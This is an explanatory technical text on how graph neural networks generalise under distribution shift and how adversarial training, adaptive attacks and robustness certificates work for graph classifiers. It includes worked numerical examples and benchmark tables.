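Suppose a network can use two clues, the wording and the authors' hospital, to tell whether a diabetes paper is about type 1 or type 2. The wording indicates the right type for 75% of papers in every collection. The hospital does so for 90% of papers in one collection and 80% in another of equal size, because different clinics contributed. The two clues err independently. Over these two collections, the hospital is wrong for 15% of papers and the wording for 25%, so a network that minimises the average risk follows the hospital whenever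 the clues conflict. In a third collection, where the hospital is right for only half the papers, this network is wrong on 50% of them, while a network that used only the wording would be wrong on 25%.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, calculate how much weight a shortcut gets when the task is to predict a number. In their example, a node's label is the average of a stable feature over its neighbourhood, plus noise with a variance of 1. A second feature is the neighbourhood's average label, plus noise with a variance of 1 and an error that differs between environments, with variance $\sigma^2$. (An *environment* is a setting that data come from, such as a hospital or a year.) The average risk is lowest with the weights

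$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

If the environments do not differ, each feature gets a weight of 1/2. As the training data become more varied, the shortcut's weight falls to 1/3 when $\sigma^2 = 1$ and to 1/10 when $\sigma^2 = 8$, but it never reaches zero.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, measured the effect on synthetic graphs. The network had to recognise a small pattern, such as a house or a cycle, inside a larger graph. In the training data, each pattern tended to appear with a particular type of surrounding graph. Houses, for example, usually appeared next to a hexagon. As the researchers raised the strength of this association from 0.33 to 0.90, accuracy on new graphs fell from 59% to 50%. The same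 kind of network reached 89% when training and test graphs came from one shuffled pool.

### What can change

*GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graphs under distribution shift, distinguishes covariate shift, where only the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes. The hospital example is a concept shift because the same hospital implies a different type of diabetes in the third collection.

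Graph inputs can differ from the training data in their features or structure. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a split of the GOOD benchmark in which the training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes and the test graphs have 68 to 155. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) trains on the best-connected 60% of a graph's nodes and tests on the least-connected 20%.

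Class frequencies can change too. In Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, the share of fraud falls by more than a factor of ten between training and test data, while each class looks roughly the same as before, according to *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026). If the share of fraud falls from 10% in training to 1%, for example, a transaction that the model gives a 50% chance of fraud should instead get about 8%. Anyone who knows the new share can make this correction without retraining, so a special training objective is unnecessary if nothing else has changed.

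A change in the relation between input and label is harder to correct. *Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) studies nodes whose labels change over time. On an academic network, a GCN trained on all past snapshots merged into one graph correctly classified 73% of these nodes and 96% of the nodes with stable labels.

Shifts in real graph data are rarely purely covariate or purely concept shifts. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that GOOD can produce pure shifts of either kind only on synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features. A method that does well on a pure shift may therefore do worse on a real one.

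### Minimising the worst group's risk

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the average risk with the worst risk over a set of possible data distributions. If the training data fall into groups, such as classes or hospitals, the objective is

$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(f) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad D(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the risk of network $f$ in group $g$. The weights $q_g$ add up to 1 and define a new mixture $Q$ of the groups, and $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from the training mixture $P$. Training alternates between two steps: raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss, and updating the network on the reweighted loss.

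Suppose one network has risks of 0.2 and 0.6 in two equally large groups, and another has a risk of 0.45 in both. Average-risk training selects the first network, whose mean risk is 0.40. If the group weights can take any value, DRO selects the second, because the first network's worst-case risk is 0.6. If a limit $\rho$ restricts how far the mixture can change, DRO selects the second network only when the limit allows a weight above 62.5% on the harder group.

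DRO is useful for rare classes. In Zhou and Ren's synthetic data, one class has 300 of the 15,300 training graphs, so a network can get all of them wrong and still have an average error of only 2%. Their version of DRO adds a second constraint that shifts weight towards classes with similar features, where they expect the most mistakes. For example, a classifier of dogs and cats is more likely to confuse huskies with malamutes than with cats. But wrong labels also cause high losses, so they combine DRO with the neighbour-based weights described earlier.

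Group DRO prepares a network only for new mixtures of the groups it trained on. In the hospital example, DRO still chooses the hospital because its worst risk is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the wording. Another version of DRO accounts for every distribution within some distance of the training data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025), which covers machine learning in general, describes this approach as over-pessimistic.

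### Making the risk equal across environments

*Invariant learning* looks for a rule that works equally well in every environment. One such method, variance-risk extrapolation (VREx), adds the variance of the risks to their mean:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_e[R_e(f)] + \beta\,\text{Var}_e[R_e(f)]$$

For the two networks above, risks of 0.2 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.04, while risks of 0.45 and 0.45 have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of zero. The objective is $0.40 + 0.04\beta$ for the unequal network and 0.45 for the equal one, so the equal network has the lower objective when $\beta$ exceeds 1.25. In the hospital example, using error rates as risks, $\beta$ would have to exceed 40 before the wording gave the lower objective, because the two collections differ so little. The objective must include the mean because a network that guesses at random also has equal risks everywhere.

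*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) instead multiplies the logits by a factor $w$ and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss at $w = 1$. Temperature scaling makes the same adjustment to the logits, so the penalty is zero only if the best temperature is 1 in every environment. A network that predicts from the hospital with a confidence of 0.85 is penalised, because it is right 90% of the time in one collection and 80% in the other. It would avoid the penalty by predicting from the wording with a confidence of 0.75, which matches its accuracy in both collections.

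Both methods need data from several environments, but a node-level task often has only one graph. Wu and colleagues therefore generate environments in EERM (*explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation*). It trains $K$ generators, each of which adds and deletes a limited number of edges. The generators learn to make the network's losses $L_1, \dots, L_K$ on the edited graphs as unequal as possible, while the network minimises

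$$\text{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_K) + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the mean instead of the variance, so the switch between the two networks comes at $\beta = 0.8$, and smaller values favour the one with equal losses. The labels stay the same after each edit, so if an edit deletes the citations that reveal a paper's subject, the objective pushes the network to ignore useful evidence. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2022), which proposes a competing method, makes a related criticism that EERM maximises the variance "blindly", without modelling which features are stable.

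Wu and colleagues tested EERM on Arxiv, a citation network, by training on papers from before 2011. The table gives accuracy in percent on later papers. GPRGNN is a network that learns how much to use information from nodes at each distance in the graph.

| Network and training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, average risk | 42.1 | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.6 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
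| GPRGNN, average risk | 47.3 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 |

EERM helps most on the latest papers, but switching from GraphSAGE to GPRGNN gains about five points even with ordinary training. On Elliptic, EERM raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by about 10% on average over ordinary training, although both methods did worse after the closure of a dark market changed the pattern of transactions. On friendship networks from universities that were not in the training data, accuracy was between 50% and 57% with either method. The task has only two classes, so neither network had learned much that carried over to the new universities.

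### Keeping only a stable subgraph

CIGA, the method of Chen and colleagues, is for tasks with one label per graph. It assumes that each graph $G$ consists of a part $G_c$ that reflects the cause of the label and a part $G_s$ that varies with the environment. One GNN selects a subgraph $\hat{G}_c$, and a second predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Ideally the selected subgraph would be informative about the label and independent of the environment, but the environments are usually unknown. The first version of CIGA therefore uses pairs of graphs with the same label:

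$$\max\ I(\hat{G}_c;Y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c|\le s_c} I(\hat{G}_c;\tilde{G}_c\mid Y)$$

Here $\tilde{G}_c$ is the subgraph selected from another graph with the same label, and $s_c$ is a size limit. If one graph contains a house and a hexagon and another contains a house and a star, they share the house. In practice, training pulls the representations of subgraphs with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart.

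Without the size limit, the selector could keep the whole graph. The second version drops the limit and also rewards the discarded part for containing information about the label, as long as that part is no more informative than the selected one. Moving a hexagon from the selected part to the discarded part then improves the objective, because the house already contains the information the classifier needs.

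The table compares this second version with other objectives. The synthetic columns give accuracy in percent for two strengths of the misleading link. The drug columns give ROC-AUC in percent for predicting a molecule's activity.

| Training | Synthetic, 0.33 | Synthetic, 0.90 | Drugs, new scaffolds | Drugs, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 59.5 | 49.6 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| IRM | 57.2 | 45.7 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
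| VREx | 54.6 | 48.9 | 68.9 | 66.3 |
| CIGA | 77.3 | 63.4 | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Average risk, shuffled data | 88.7 | 88.7 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

CIGA closes 61% of the gap to the shuffled data in the first column, but only about 5% on drugs with new scaffolds. The synthetic graphs match its assumptions exactly, since each consists of a pattern and an irrelevant remainder, while a molecule's activity may depend on several parts at once. The comparison also disadvantages IRM and VREx, because Chen and colleagues gave them random groups of graphs as environments. These groups differ only by chance, so they provide little information about which features are stable.

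### When the stable part cannot be found

Invariant learning relies on three assumptions: the training environments differ enough to expose the shortcut, the input contains a cause of the label that predicts it equally well in every environment, and the learner can separate that cause from everything else. If the hospital had predicted the label correctly for 85% of papers in both collections, the first assumption would fail, and even someone who knew which collection each paper came from could not tell that the hospital was the unstable clue.

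CIGA has a stricter condition, which is that the stable part must be more closely tied to the label than the shortcut is. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) point this out in a follow-up from the same group, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* The hospital example fails this condition because the hospital predicts the label wrongly less often than the wording does.

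Their paper also proves that generating or inferring environments cannot work without further assumptions. For example, in two equally large collections, the wording might be wrong for 20% of papers in each, while the hospital is wrong for 10% in one and 30% in the other. Someone who knows which collection each paper came from can see that only the hospital's reliability varies. After pooling, both clues are wrong for 20% of papers, and exchanging them would leave the data unchanged. Any algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore fail either in this case or in the one where the wording's reliability varies and the hospital's does not.

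Generated environments can even make things worse. DIR and GREA build new training graphs by combining the apparently stable part of one graph with the remainder of another, and keep the first graph's label. If such a method wrongly identifies the hospital as the stable part in the original example, it shuffles the wording at random. The wording then fails to match the label half the time in the new data, while the hospital still fails to match it only 15% of the time, so the new data reinforce the mistake.

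GALA, their fix, assumes that either the stable part or the shortcut predicts the label more strongly, and that the stronger one stays stronger when the environments are mixed. It trains an assistant network that is prone to shortcuts, then splits the training graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly. In the hospital example, an assistant that follows the hospital is right on 85% of papers. The hospital indicates the correct type for all the papers the assistant got right and none of those it got wrong, while the wording indicates the correct type for 75% of papers in each set. GALA then pulls together the representations of examples that have the same label but come from different sets, which favours the wording. This result depends on the choice of assistant, because the same steps would favour the hospital if the assistant followed the wording.

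Message passing makes the stable feature harder to separate, even with known environments. In *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study a model similar to Wu and colleagues', in which the label depends on a stable feature averaged over a certain number of steps. They prove that IRM and VREx can find the stable feature when there is no graph, but that on a graph both objectives also have solutions that use the shortcut. If the label depends on neighbours one step away but the network averages over two steps, how well the stable feature predicts the label depends on each environment's edges, so dropping the shortcut no longer makes the risks equal. The network must also learn the right number of steps, and penalties on the loss alone don't constrain that number enough.

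The proposed fix, CIA, penalises the distance between the representations of nodes that have the same class but come from different environments. A variant, CIA-LRA, needs no environment labels. It compares nodes roughly two to six edges apart, because more distant members of a class may also differ in their stable features, and it uses the class labels around each node to choose which pairs to align. Averaged over four data sets with covariate shift, accuracy was 57.7% with average-risk training, 57.6% with IRM, 58.5% with VREx, 59.7% with CIA and 61.9% with CIA-LRA. The proof that CIA removes the shortcut applies to a simplified linear network that can learn the right number of steps, which a GCN with a fixed number of layers may not be able to do.

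Too much alignment is also harmful. *DivIL* (2025) describes *over-invariance*, in which a penalty removes the shortcut but also useful detail from the stable part. If type 1 papers share a few common phrases and many rarer ones, a network that must represent them all alike may keep only the common phrases and then fail on a new paper that uses only the rarer ones.

### Training for flat minima

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) needs no environments or stable subgraph. It minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

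$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(w+\delta)$$

Suppose the loss is $0.10 + 50\delta^2$ around one minimum and $0.12 + 2\delta^2$ around another, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights. Ordinary training favors the first minimum because its loss is lower. If the weights can change by up to $\rho = 0.1$, the worst losses are 0.60 and 0.14, so SAM favors the flatter second minimum. SAM is used in the hope that a small change in the data will affect the loss much as a small change in the weights does.

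Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, apply this idea to whole-graph classification. They noticed that networks often misclassify test graphs that closely resemble training graphs. To study this, they estimate how far an input can move before the prediction flips:

$$r(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|}$$

where the margin $g$ is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. Paper B in the four-paper example has logits of 0.41 and −0.41 after message passing. Its margin is 0.82, and the margin falls by 2 for every unit by which the averaged feature falls, so the radius is 0.41. For paper A it is 1.32. In their experiment, this radius kept shrinking during training, and test accuracy peaked and then fell while training accuracy still rose.

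E2A trains a generator to produce representations like those of each class, moves these representations towards higher energy, and then fine-tunes the network to classify them correctly and lower their energy. This is closer to training on perturbed features, which the next section covers, than to SAM, which perturbs the weights. The fine-tuning also lowers the energy of unfamiliar inputs, which some OOD detectors use to identify them.

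The theoretical link between energy and the radius is weak. Qiu and colleagues state as a theorem that energy falls as the radius grows, but this does not hold for all logits. Logits of 5 and 5 have an energy of −5.69 and a radius of zero, while logits of 1 and −1 have a higher energy, −1.13, and a positive radius. The reported results are still strong. E2A was best on 12 of 13 data splits and beat average-risk training by up to 24.5 percentage points on synthetic graphs and 12.7 on drug data. These gains are more direct evidence for generating difficult examples than for flatness as the explanation.

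### What the comparisons found

GOOD was the first benchmark to compare covariate and concept shift on the same data, using 11 data sets and 10 training methods. A method could succeed under one kind of shift and fail under the other. On the HIV molecules, for example, DIR did well when the relation between size and label changed (concept shift) but poorly when only the sizes changed (covariate shift).

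*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) compares newer methods on the same benchmark. The table shows each method's average score in percent and the standard deviation across runs. Motif is a synthetic task like the one with houses and cycles, and the HIV task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus.

| Training | Motif, new base graphs | Motif, larger graphs | HIV, new scaffolds | HIV, new sizes |
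|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 60.9 ± 2.1 | 46.6 ± 7.1 | 69.6 ± 2.4 | 59.2 ± 2.3 |
| IRM | 64.9 ± 4.9 | 54.5 ± 3.3 | 70.2 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 1.6 |
| VREx | 61.6 ± 6.6 | 55.9 ± 9.4 | 69.3 ± 3.5 | 58.5 ± 2.3 |
| DIR | 64.4 ± 2.0 | 43.1 ± 2.8 | 68.4 ± 2.5 | 57.7 ± 3.8 |
| CIGA | 67.8 ± 2.4 | 51.9 ± 5.2 | 69.4 ± 2.0 | 61.8 ± 1.7 |

Several methods help on the synthetic graphs, but on the molecules, most differences from average-risk training are smaller than the variation between runs. ODP-Bench likewise reports that no algorithm has shown a significant improvement over average-risk training in machine learning generally.

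A special objective can also make predictions much worse. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reports errors on *GOOD-ZINC*, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. When the test molecules differed in size from the training molecules, the error was 0.23 with average-risk training and 0.58 with IRM. When the relation between size and the target changed instead, IRM was slightly better, at 0.134 against 0.141.

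Results from 2026 are more favourable to the newer methods, but they come from the methods' own designers. Besides E2A, *SCL-GNN* (2026), which trains against spurious correlations, reports gains of 5.8% and 7.1% over the next-best method on the hardest time split of Arxiv, for two architectures. All the methods still lost accuracy as the time gap grew. Baselines also differ between papers. Average-risk training scores 46.6% on the larger Motif graphs in *Raising the Bar* and 53.5% in the work of Qiu and colleagues, a difference as large as many claimed improvements. It is sensible to test on held-out data that differ in the expected way, such as later years or new scaffolds, and to keep average-risk training unless another objective clearly beats it there. It is also sensible to test calibration on these data, because *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*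 (2026) notes that methods such as EERM have not been evaluated for it.

Larger shifts usually hurt performance more. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) tested three models for graphs that change over time on nine data sets, and found that the models' precision was negatively correlated with the size of the shift (−0.81 to −0.93). The data sets also differ in other ways, so the shift may not fully explain the differences in precision.

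The same change in graph properties can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the training data. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) generated families of synthetic graphs in which each community of nodes keeps its meaning from graph to graph. They trained networks to identify the communities and then changed one property at a time. Raising homophily by 0.1 could reduce accuracy for networks trained on graphs with low homophily, but increase it for those trained on graphs with medium homophily.

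In a simplified case with two classes and one neighbour per node, the same rise in homophily can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the training graph. If 5% of neighbours share a node's class in training (a homophily of 0.05), the best rule is to predict the opposite of the neighbour's class, which is right 95% of the time. When homophily rises to 0.15, this rule is right only 85% of the time. If training homophily is 0.55, the best rule is to copy the neighbour's class, and the same rise of 0.1 improves accuracy from 55% to 65%. A penalty for unequal risks would apply to both changes, although the second improves accuracy.

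The effect of graph size also depended on the task. When the test graphs had several hundred more nodes than the training graphs, accuracy at identifying communities fell by only about 2%, because that task depends mainly on a node's surroundings. Three architectures were good at counting the triangles in a whole graph when the test graphs were the same size as the training graphs. On larger graphs, GIN, a standard message-passing network, lost accuracy. The other two, which go beyond ordinary message passing, stayed accurate, although one ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

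## Training against deliberate changes to the graph

An attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. *Adversarial training* prepares a network for this by minimising the loss on the worst graph that the attacker could produce. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\ \sum_i \ell\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\, y_i\bigr)$$

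where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on labelled node $i$, and $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of graphs that the attacker may make from the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$. Group DRO has the same form, but its inner maximum runs over mixtures of groups instead of altered graphs.

In the example of the four diabetes papers, the GCN has a loss of 0.07 on paper A. A network that applies the same weights to A's own feature and ignores the edges has a loss of 0.13, so ordinary training on A would favor the GCN. The worst single edge change, adding A–D, raises the GCN's loss to 1.08 and leaves the other network's loss at 0.13, so adversarial training on A would favor the network that ignores the edges.

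A budget usually defines the set $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$. A *global* budget limits how many edges the attacker can add or delete in the whole graph, and a *local* budget limits how many at each node. A larger budget makes the edges less trustworthy, and with no limit the best network would not use them.

Attackers can also act at different times. In an *evasion* attack, the weights are already fixed and the attacker changes the graph at test time. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker changes the graph before training and has to anticipate how training will respond. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write poisoning as

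$$\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{A}}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{\mathbf{A}},\mathbf{X})\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{A}},\mathbf{X})\bigr)$$

A fraudster who adds links to get past a bank's existing detector is evading it. If the bank later trains a new detector on those links, the links also poison the new detector. Adversarial training as defined above is a defence against evasion rather than poisoning, because it assumes that the training graph is clean.

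### Why nodes with few neighbours are easier to move

Suppose a network classifies a paper by the mean of its neighbours' features, with a positive mean indicating type 1. A type 1 paper has $k$ neighbours, all with a feature of 1, and an attacker links it to a paper with a feature of −4. The mean becomes

$$\frac{k-4}{k+1}$$

With 3 neighbours, the mean falls from 1 to −0.25 and the prediction flips. With 30 neighbours, it falls only to 0.84, and the attacker would need eight such edges to flip the prediction. The two attacks are similar in size relative to the number of neighbours (1 in 3 and 8 in 30). This fits the finding of Mujkanovic and colleagues that the budget needed to make a network misclassify a single node is usually proportional to the node's degree. But when they attacked all the test nodes together, nodes of high and low degree were about equally likely to be misclassified.

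One defence is to replace the mean with the Soft Median, a weighted mean that gives little weight to neighbours far from the median (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, 2021). If three of a node's neighbours have a feature value of 1 and a malicious fourth has −4, the median is still 1, so the malicious neighbour has little influence.

### Searching for the worst edges

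The inner maximum is hard to find. A graph of 2,800 nodes has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker may flip any combination of them within the budget. Gradient methods need quantities that vary smoothly, while an edge is either present or absent. The usual solution is to give each pair a flip probability $P_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and to treat the edge as having a fractional weight:

$$\hat{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}(1-P_{ij}) + (1-A_{ij})P_{ij}$$

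Each round of training then has these steps:

1. Compute how the attack loss changes with each $P_{ij}$, and raise the probabilities that increase it.
2. Lower the probabilities where necessary so that their sum stays within the budget, and repeat from step 1.
3. Draw actual edge flips from the final probabilities, keeping to the budget.
4. Update the network's weights on the resulting graph.

The third step matters because a fractional graph can give a misleading result. If the attacker on paper A splits a budget of one edge equally between A–D and A–C, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.48, which looks like a successful attack. With the whole edge A–C, the probability is 0.70 and the attack fails, while with the whole edge A–D it is 0.34. An attacker can sample whole edges several times and keep the most harmful result.

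Some methods obtain the probabilities differently. For example, *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to propose the flips and a third to penalise altered graphs that look unrealistic.

Memory is another obstacle. An attack that stores every pair of nodes needs about 20 GB on PubMed, and for Arxiv, which has 169,000 nodes, the matrix of pairs alone would take 115 GB. Geisler and colleagues therefore consider only a random block of pairs at a time. They keep the pairs that look harmful and replace the rest with new random ones.

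### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

The attack also needs a loss to maximise. Cross-entropy, an obvious choice, can be increased by lowering the probability of the correct class on nodes that the network already misclassifies, which does not reduce accuracy. Geisler and colleagues saw attacks on large graphs that raised the cross-entropy without lowering accuracy, because they used much of their budget on these nodes.

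The alternatives use the *margin*, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. The *Carlini–Wagner loss* pushes the margin down only until the prediction is wrong. The *tanh margin* is $-\tanh(\text{margin})$, which is steepest where the margin is zero. *Masked cross-entropy* is ordinary cross-entropy over the correctly classified nodes only. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to a node's margin in a two-class problem, before any averaging over nodes.

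| Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The node in the middle row is the easiest to misclassify. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the node that is already misclassified, and Carlini–Wagner gives equal weight to the easy node and the hard one. Masked cross-entropy avoids both problems, and in a greedy attack on PubMed it reduced accuracy by twice as much as cross-entropy did. It hardly helped in attacks that adjust edge probabilities gradually. In those attacks, once a node is misclassified, its edges stop gaining probability but still lose some whenever the attack lowers probabilities to stay within its budget, so the node gradually returns to the correct class. The tanh margin still has a gradient for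 a while after the node is misclassified, which moves the node further past the decision boundary.

A network trained against a weak attack resists only weak attacks, and testing it with a weak attack makes it look robust. Gosch and colleagues use the tanh margin for both the attack and the training loss.

### Perturbing features and hidden representations

Features that are ordinary numbers need no relaxation. FLAG, from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, leaves the edges alone and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the node features. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

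$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$$

so that every feature moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. A standard method would run all the steps and train only on the final perturbation. FLAG takes three steps, and each backward pass gives the gradient for the weights as well as for $\delta$. It then updates the weights with the average of the three gradients, so the network trains on perturbations of several sizes. There is no explicit budget, although $\alpha$ and the number of steps limit how far a feature can move.

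FLAG is mainly meant to improve accuracy on unaltered test data. On Products, a network with 2.4 million nodes, it raised a GAT's accuracy from 79.5% to 81.8%. On Arxiv, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points for a GCN and 0.1 for a GAT. On a protein network whose nodes have no features of their own, it lowered the ROC-AUC of a GCN from 72.5% to 71.7% and that of GraphSAGE from 77.7% to 76.6%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present PerturbEmbedding in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*. It perturbs the hidden representations instead. They argue that this covers the other methods, since any change to features, edges or weights also changes the representations. But training on small changes to a representation protects only against edges with small effects. Adding the edge A–D moves paper A's summed feature from 1.32 to −0.33, a change larger than the original value.

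Random noise worked about as well as adversarial noise in these tests of clean accuracy. Random perturbation of the representations was better in 11 of the 21 combinations of network and data set, and adversarial perturbation was better in 10. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from training with noise of any kind, rather than from preparing for the worst case.

*Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (Zhang, Jiang and Tang, 2026) applies the min-max objective to a network already trained on other graphs. The method freezes the network's weights and learns only *prompts*, small additions to the node representations, while an attack changes features and edges together. On two molecular data sets, it lost less ROC-AUC under attack than three other ways of adapting such a network.

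### Testing on a graph the network has already seen

Early studies tested adversarial training in the transductive setting, where the training graph already includes the test nodes. Gosch and colleagues show that a defender in this setting can achieve perfect robustness simply by keeping a copy of the clean graph and using it at test time in place of whatever graph arrives. Accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy for any network and any attack budget. They also prove that this defence is an optimal solution of the min-max problem if the underlying network has the lowest possible clean error. However, it does not protect nodes that join the graph after training, such as newly opened accounts.

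A network can learn something close to this trick. Earlier work combined adversarial training with *self-training*, in which an ordinary network first predicts pseudo-labels for all the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph, and the final network then trains on them. Those nodes include the test nodes, so the final network learns their clean predictions. When Gosch and colleagues tested the two methods separately on Cora, self-training produced most of the robustness, and adversarial training alone could even reduce it. They also trained GPRGNN, the network that learns how much to use information from each distance, with a budget as large as the number of edges. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had memorised which features go with which pseudo-label and no longer depended on the graph.

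They then moved to the inductive setting by leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph. The table gives accuracy in percent on new CiteSeer nodes, before and after an attack that changes edges. The attack's budget, the maximum number of edges it can change, is 10% or 25% of the number of edges the test nodes have. At each node, it can change at most half as many edges as the node has neighbours. Adversarial training used the same kind of attack with a budget of 20%.

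| Network and training | Clean | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 72.0 | 54.7 | 45.3 |
| GCN, adversarial | 71.8 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 74.2 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 73.7 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Soft Median network, ordinary | 72.9 | 64.2 | 61.5 |

With the larger budget, adversarial training raises the GCN's accuracy by 11 points and GPRGNN's by 19. A GCN's neighbour weights are fixed, so training can do little to reduce the influence of suspicious edges, whereas GPRGNN can change how much it relies on nodes at different distances. These results are averages over only three random splits, but the same pattern appears elsewhere. With a 25% budget, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 57.0% to 74.4% on Cora-ML, from 54.0% to 74.7% on PubMed, and from 28.4% to 33.8% on Squirrel, a heterophilic network.

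### Attacks designed for the defence

Many defences have looked strong only because they were tested with attacks that didn't take them into account. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an *adaptive* attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers usually find edge changes that harm a plain GCN and then apply them to the defended network.

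They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments, then designed adaptive attacks for each. One defence, Jaccard-GCN, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, so an attacker can add edges between nodes that are similar enough to avoid deletion. The researchers built a first working attack on it in about half an hour. Another, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, and ordinary attacks waste their changes on edges that this step removes. The researchers needed three days to find a smooth approximation of the step, which let their attack favour edges that survive it. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML then fell to 24% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges at test time, and to 9% when the attacker changed 2.5% before training.

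Adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN against attacks on the whole test set, even though the researchers had retuned them to be more robust. Two defences, the Soft Median and GRAND, kept part of their advantage in some settings. GRAND trains the network to give consistent predictions on randomly altered copies of the data.

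The seven defenses in the adaptive study did not include adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues aimed their attacks directly at each trained network, so their results meet that study's standard better than most. But their paper used closely related attacks for training and testing, and Geisler and Günnemann co-wrote that paper as well as the adaptive study and the work on margin losses. An attack on these networks by an outside group would be a stronger test.

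Later work has not always adopted adaptive testing. Yang and colleagues tested PerturbEmbedding with two standard attacks that changed 5% of the edges, but they do not say whether they aimed the attacks at the defended networks.

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic attacker who controls a few machines in a company network. The nodes are machines, the edges are connections, and the detector classifies each connection as benign or malicious. The attacker hides malicious connections by opening harmless ones to random machines. To prepare the detector, the researchers trained it normally for 100 epochs, then for another 100 with added copies of benign connections, rerouted between machines that have very few connections. These copies imitate an attack with little computation, but the researchers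 did not search for the ones that would most mislead the detector.

Hardening improved detection under attack most for a botnet called Menti. Both detectors caught all of its connections in clean traffic. Under attack, the ordinary detector caught 2.7% on average and the hardened one 92.6%. But the attacks came from earlier work, and the added training examples closely resemble them. An attacker who knew about the hardening might choose connections that look different, so the 92.6% measures resistance to a known tactic, not to the worst case.

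### What a certificate proves

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. Accuracy under the strongest known attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and the share of nodes with correct and certified predictions is a lower limit.

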